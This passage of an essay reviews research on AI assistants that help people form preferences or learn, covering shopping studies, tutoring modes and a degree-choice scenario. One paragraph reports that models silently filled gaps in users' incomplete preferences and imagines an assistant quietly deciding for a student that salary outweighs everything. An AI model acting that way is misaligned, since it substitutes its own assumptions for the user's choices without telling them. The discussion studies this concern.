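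The models' best scores were 56% for clothes, 46% for films and 20% for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had all the customer's preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the customer form them. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they didn't explain technical features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked customers to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, so better communication could help even without a better model.

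A real shopper might like another sweater just as much as the target, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean an unhappy customer. The more important problem here is that the target fixes each simulated customer's preferences in advance, as with DiscoverLLM's simulated users, even though the paper is about constructing preferences. If the target has a deep tread, the customer will want a deep tread as soon as the assistant explains what that is, no matter how it explains it.

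Real customers might respond to how an assistant frames a feature. An assistant could truthfully describe a deep tread as safer on mud or as heavier to walk in, and someone with no earlier view could end up wanting it or avoiding it depending on which description they heard. Either way, they would count as having formed a preference, and neither the sweater study nor COSHOP could show which preference suited them better. Both studies also end after a single conversation, so they can't show whether people still know what they want when they next go shopping.

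### What developers have done

Several companies offer modes that ask students questions, give hints and check whether they have understood, instead of answering immediately. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Google's Gemini has Guided Learning, and Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode. A student can usually leave the mode and ask for the answer in an ordinary chat, an option much like the chess players' button.

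The best evidence comes from tutors that researchers built or adapted, not from these products. The hint-giving tutor in Bastani and colleagues' Turkish school trial avoided the harm caused by the plain chatbot but didn't raise exam scores. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a better result by Kestin and colleagues, whose physics students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active classroom sessions.

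*Integrating Self-Regulated Learning in Generative AI Chatbots* reports a possible trade-off. In a four-week Python course, students whose chatbot encouraged them to manage their own learning became better at doing so, while students with a more basic chatbot had better immediate results. The study had only 38 students, and the researchers didn't assign them to the chatbots at random.

Companies have also written rules about dependence. In the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to encourage independent thinking and to accept the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve their skills.

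This rule suits the chess players, who wanted to improve and knew they were pressing the button too often. It is harder to apply to the newcomer, who doesn't know she would love Ethiopian food and so can't easily say whether she would endorse never finding out. A written rule also isn't evidence of what users learn.

### Choosing a degree with three different assistants

Suppose Ana, who is 18, has to choose a degree. She is good at math and liked biology at school, but has never studied economics or linguistics. In her second year, she will have to choose a specialization.

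If the assistant **acts at once**, it compares Ana's grades and interests with the records of thousands of students and enrolls her in economics. This takes a minute, and the prediction may be better than her own guess. She will find out whether she likes economics by studying it. But if she is unhappy after a year, she may not know whether she dislikes the subject, the large lectures or the amount of statistics, because she encountered them all together. She will also have had no practice weighing these things when she chooses her specialization, and changing degrees could set her back a year.

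In one design, the assistant first spends half an hour asking Ana about salary, location and the kind of work she wants. She can answer some of these questions easily, and one about living near her family might make her think about something she had ignored. But she doesn't know whether she would enjoy mathematical proofs. If she says yes to be helpful, the assistant may treat her guess as a settled preference.

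The assistant may also fill gaps in Ana's stated preferences without telling her. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models incomplete rankings and asked questions the rankings couldn't answer. The models often answered anyway. When they compared bundles of items, for example, they usually favored the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if the other contained 20 items. An assistant that did this with Ana could decide that a high salary outweighed everything else just because she had listed it first.

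An assistant can **show varied options, then step back**. It arranges for Ana to try an economics problem set, a linguistics seminar and a day in a biology lab. It picks activities that help her tell which features she likes, such as math with and without group work. She predicts how much she will enjoy each activity, then compares her prediction with how much she did. The assistant then stops recommending and lets her choose.

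This design resembles the robots that explored on a person's behalf and then watched them choose, except that the assistant doesn't take over at the end. Ana gets more variety than she would probably have found herself, and she weighs the options on her own. The process takes her several days, and she may resent an assistant that obviously has a prediction and won't share it. A single seminar can also mislead her about a subject that becomes enjoyable only with skill. The assistant still influences her through its choice of activities, since she can't come to love a subject it left out.

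If Ana has a week until the deadline, asking first and explaining the main differences may be the best she can do. If she has all summer, the varied options look better, especially if the assistant shares its prediction after she has made her own choice, so that she gets a second opinion without it replacing her own. But the evidence for this approach comes mostly from simulations and studies of other tasks. *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) proposes an experiment that would test part of it by giving people identical help either immediately or after they have explored alone, then measuring how widely they explore without help.

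### Who decides when to withhold help

When people can ask for help whenever they want, some ask much more often than others. In the data Buçinca and colleagues collected for their adaptive system, people high in need for cognition opened the AI's advice 52% of the time it was available on request, compared with 21% for people low in it. By the end of the chess study, players were asking for the best move every three or four moves.

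People could instead set limits on help before they face a hard problem. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes a puzzle study in which some participants chose beforehand how long they had to be idle before help arrived. Some of the chess players might have welcomed such a limit. When asked what they would want in future training, 40% of those with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer. Glessmer suspects that they wanted to avoid the temptation, although some may just have disliked the tips. The objection that withholding help is paternalistic is much weaker when people set the limit themselves.

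If the software decides when to step back, it needs a measure of what the person can do alone. Wu and colleagues found that people's performance with AI overestimated how well they later did without it, so good results with AI don't show that it is safe to step back. The assistant would sometimes have to let people choose alone, as random outages did for the simulated film viewers. People may also become worse at managing their own learning if software does it for them. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), recommending hints lowered the top third's self-regulated learning by 0.48 standard deviations, and recommending answers lowered it by 0.97, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

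A company may remove obstacles that help users learn because users dislike them, or withhold help to save money and describe this as educational. A school can reasonably insist on unaided work because its students came to learn. A travel app doesn't have that justification, so it should probably make unaided work optional.

Withholding help makes most sense when someone will face similar choices again, can afford mistakes, and gets feedback soon enough to learn from them. Choosing where to have dinner in a new city or which first-year elective to take meets all three conditions. An urgent medical decision fails at least two, and a patient who wants to understand their priorities can discuss them with a doctor and still get a good recommendation. The assistant can also just choose when a decision meets the conditions but would teach people little that they care about, such as which phone plan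 to buy.
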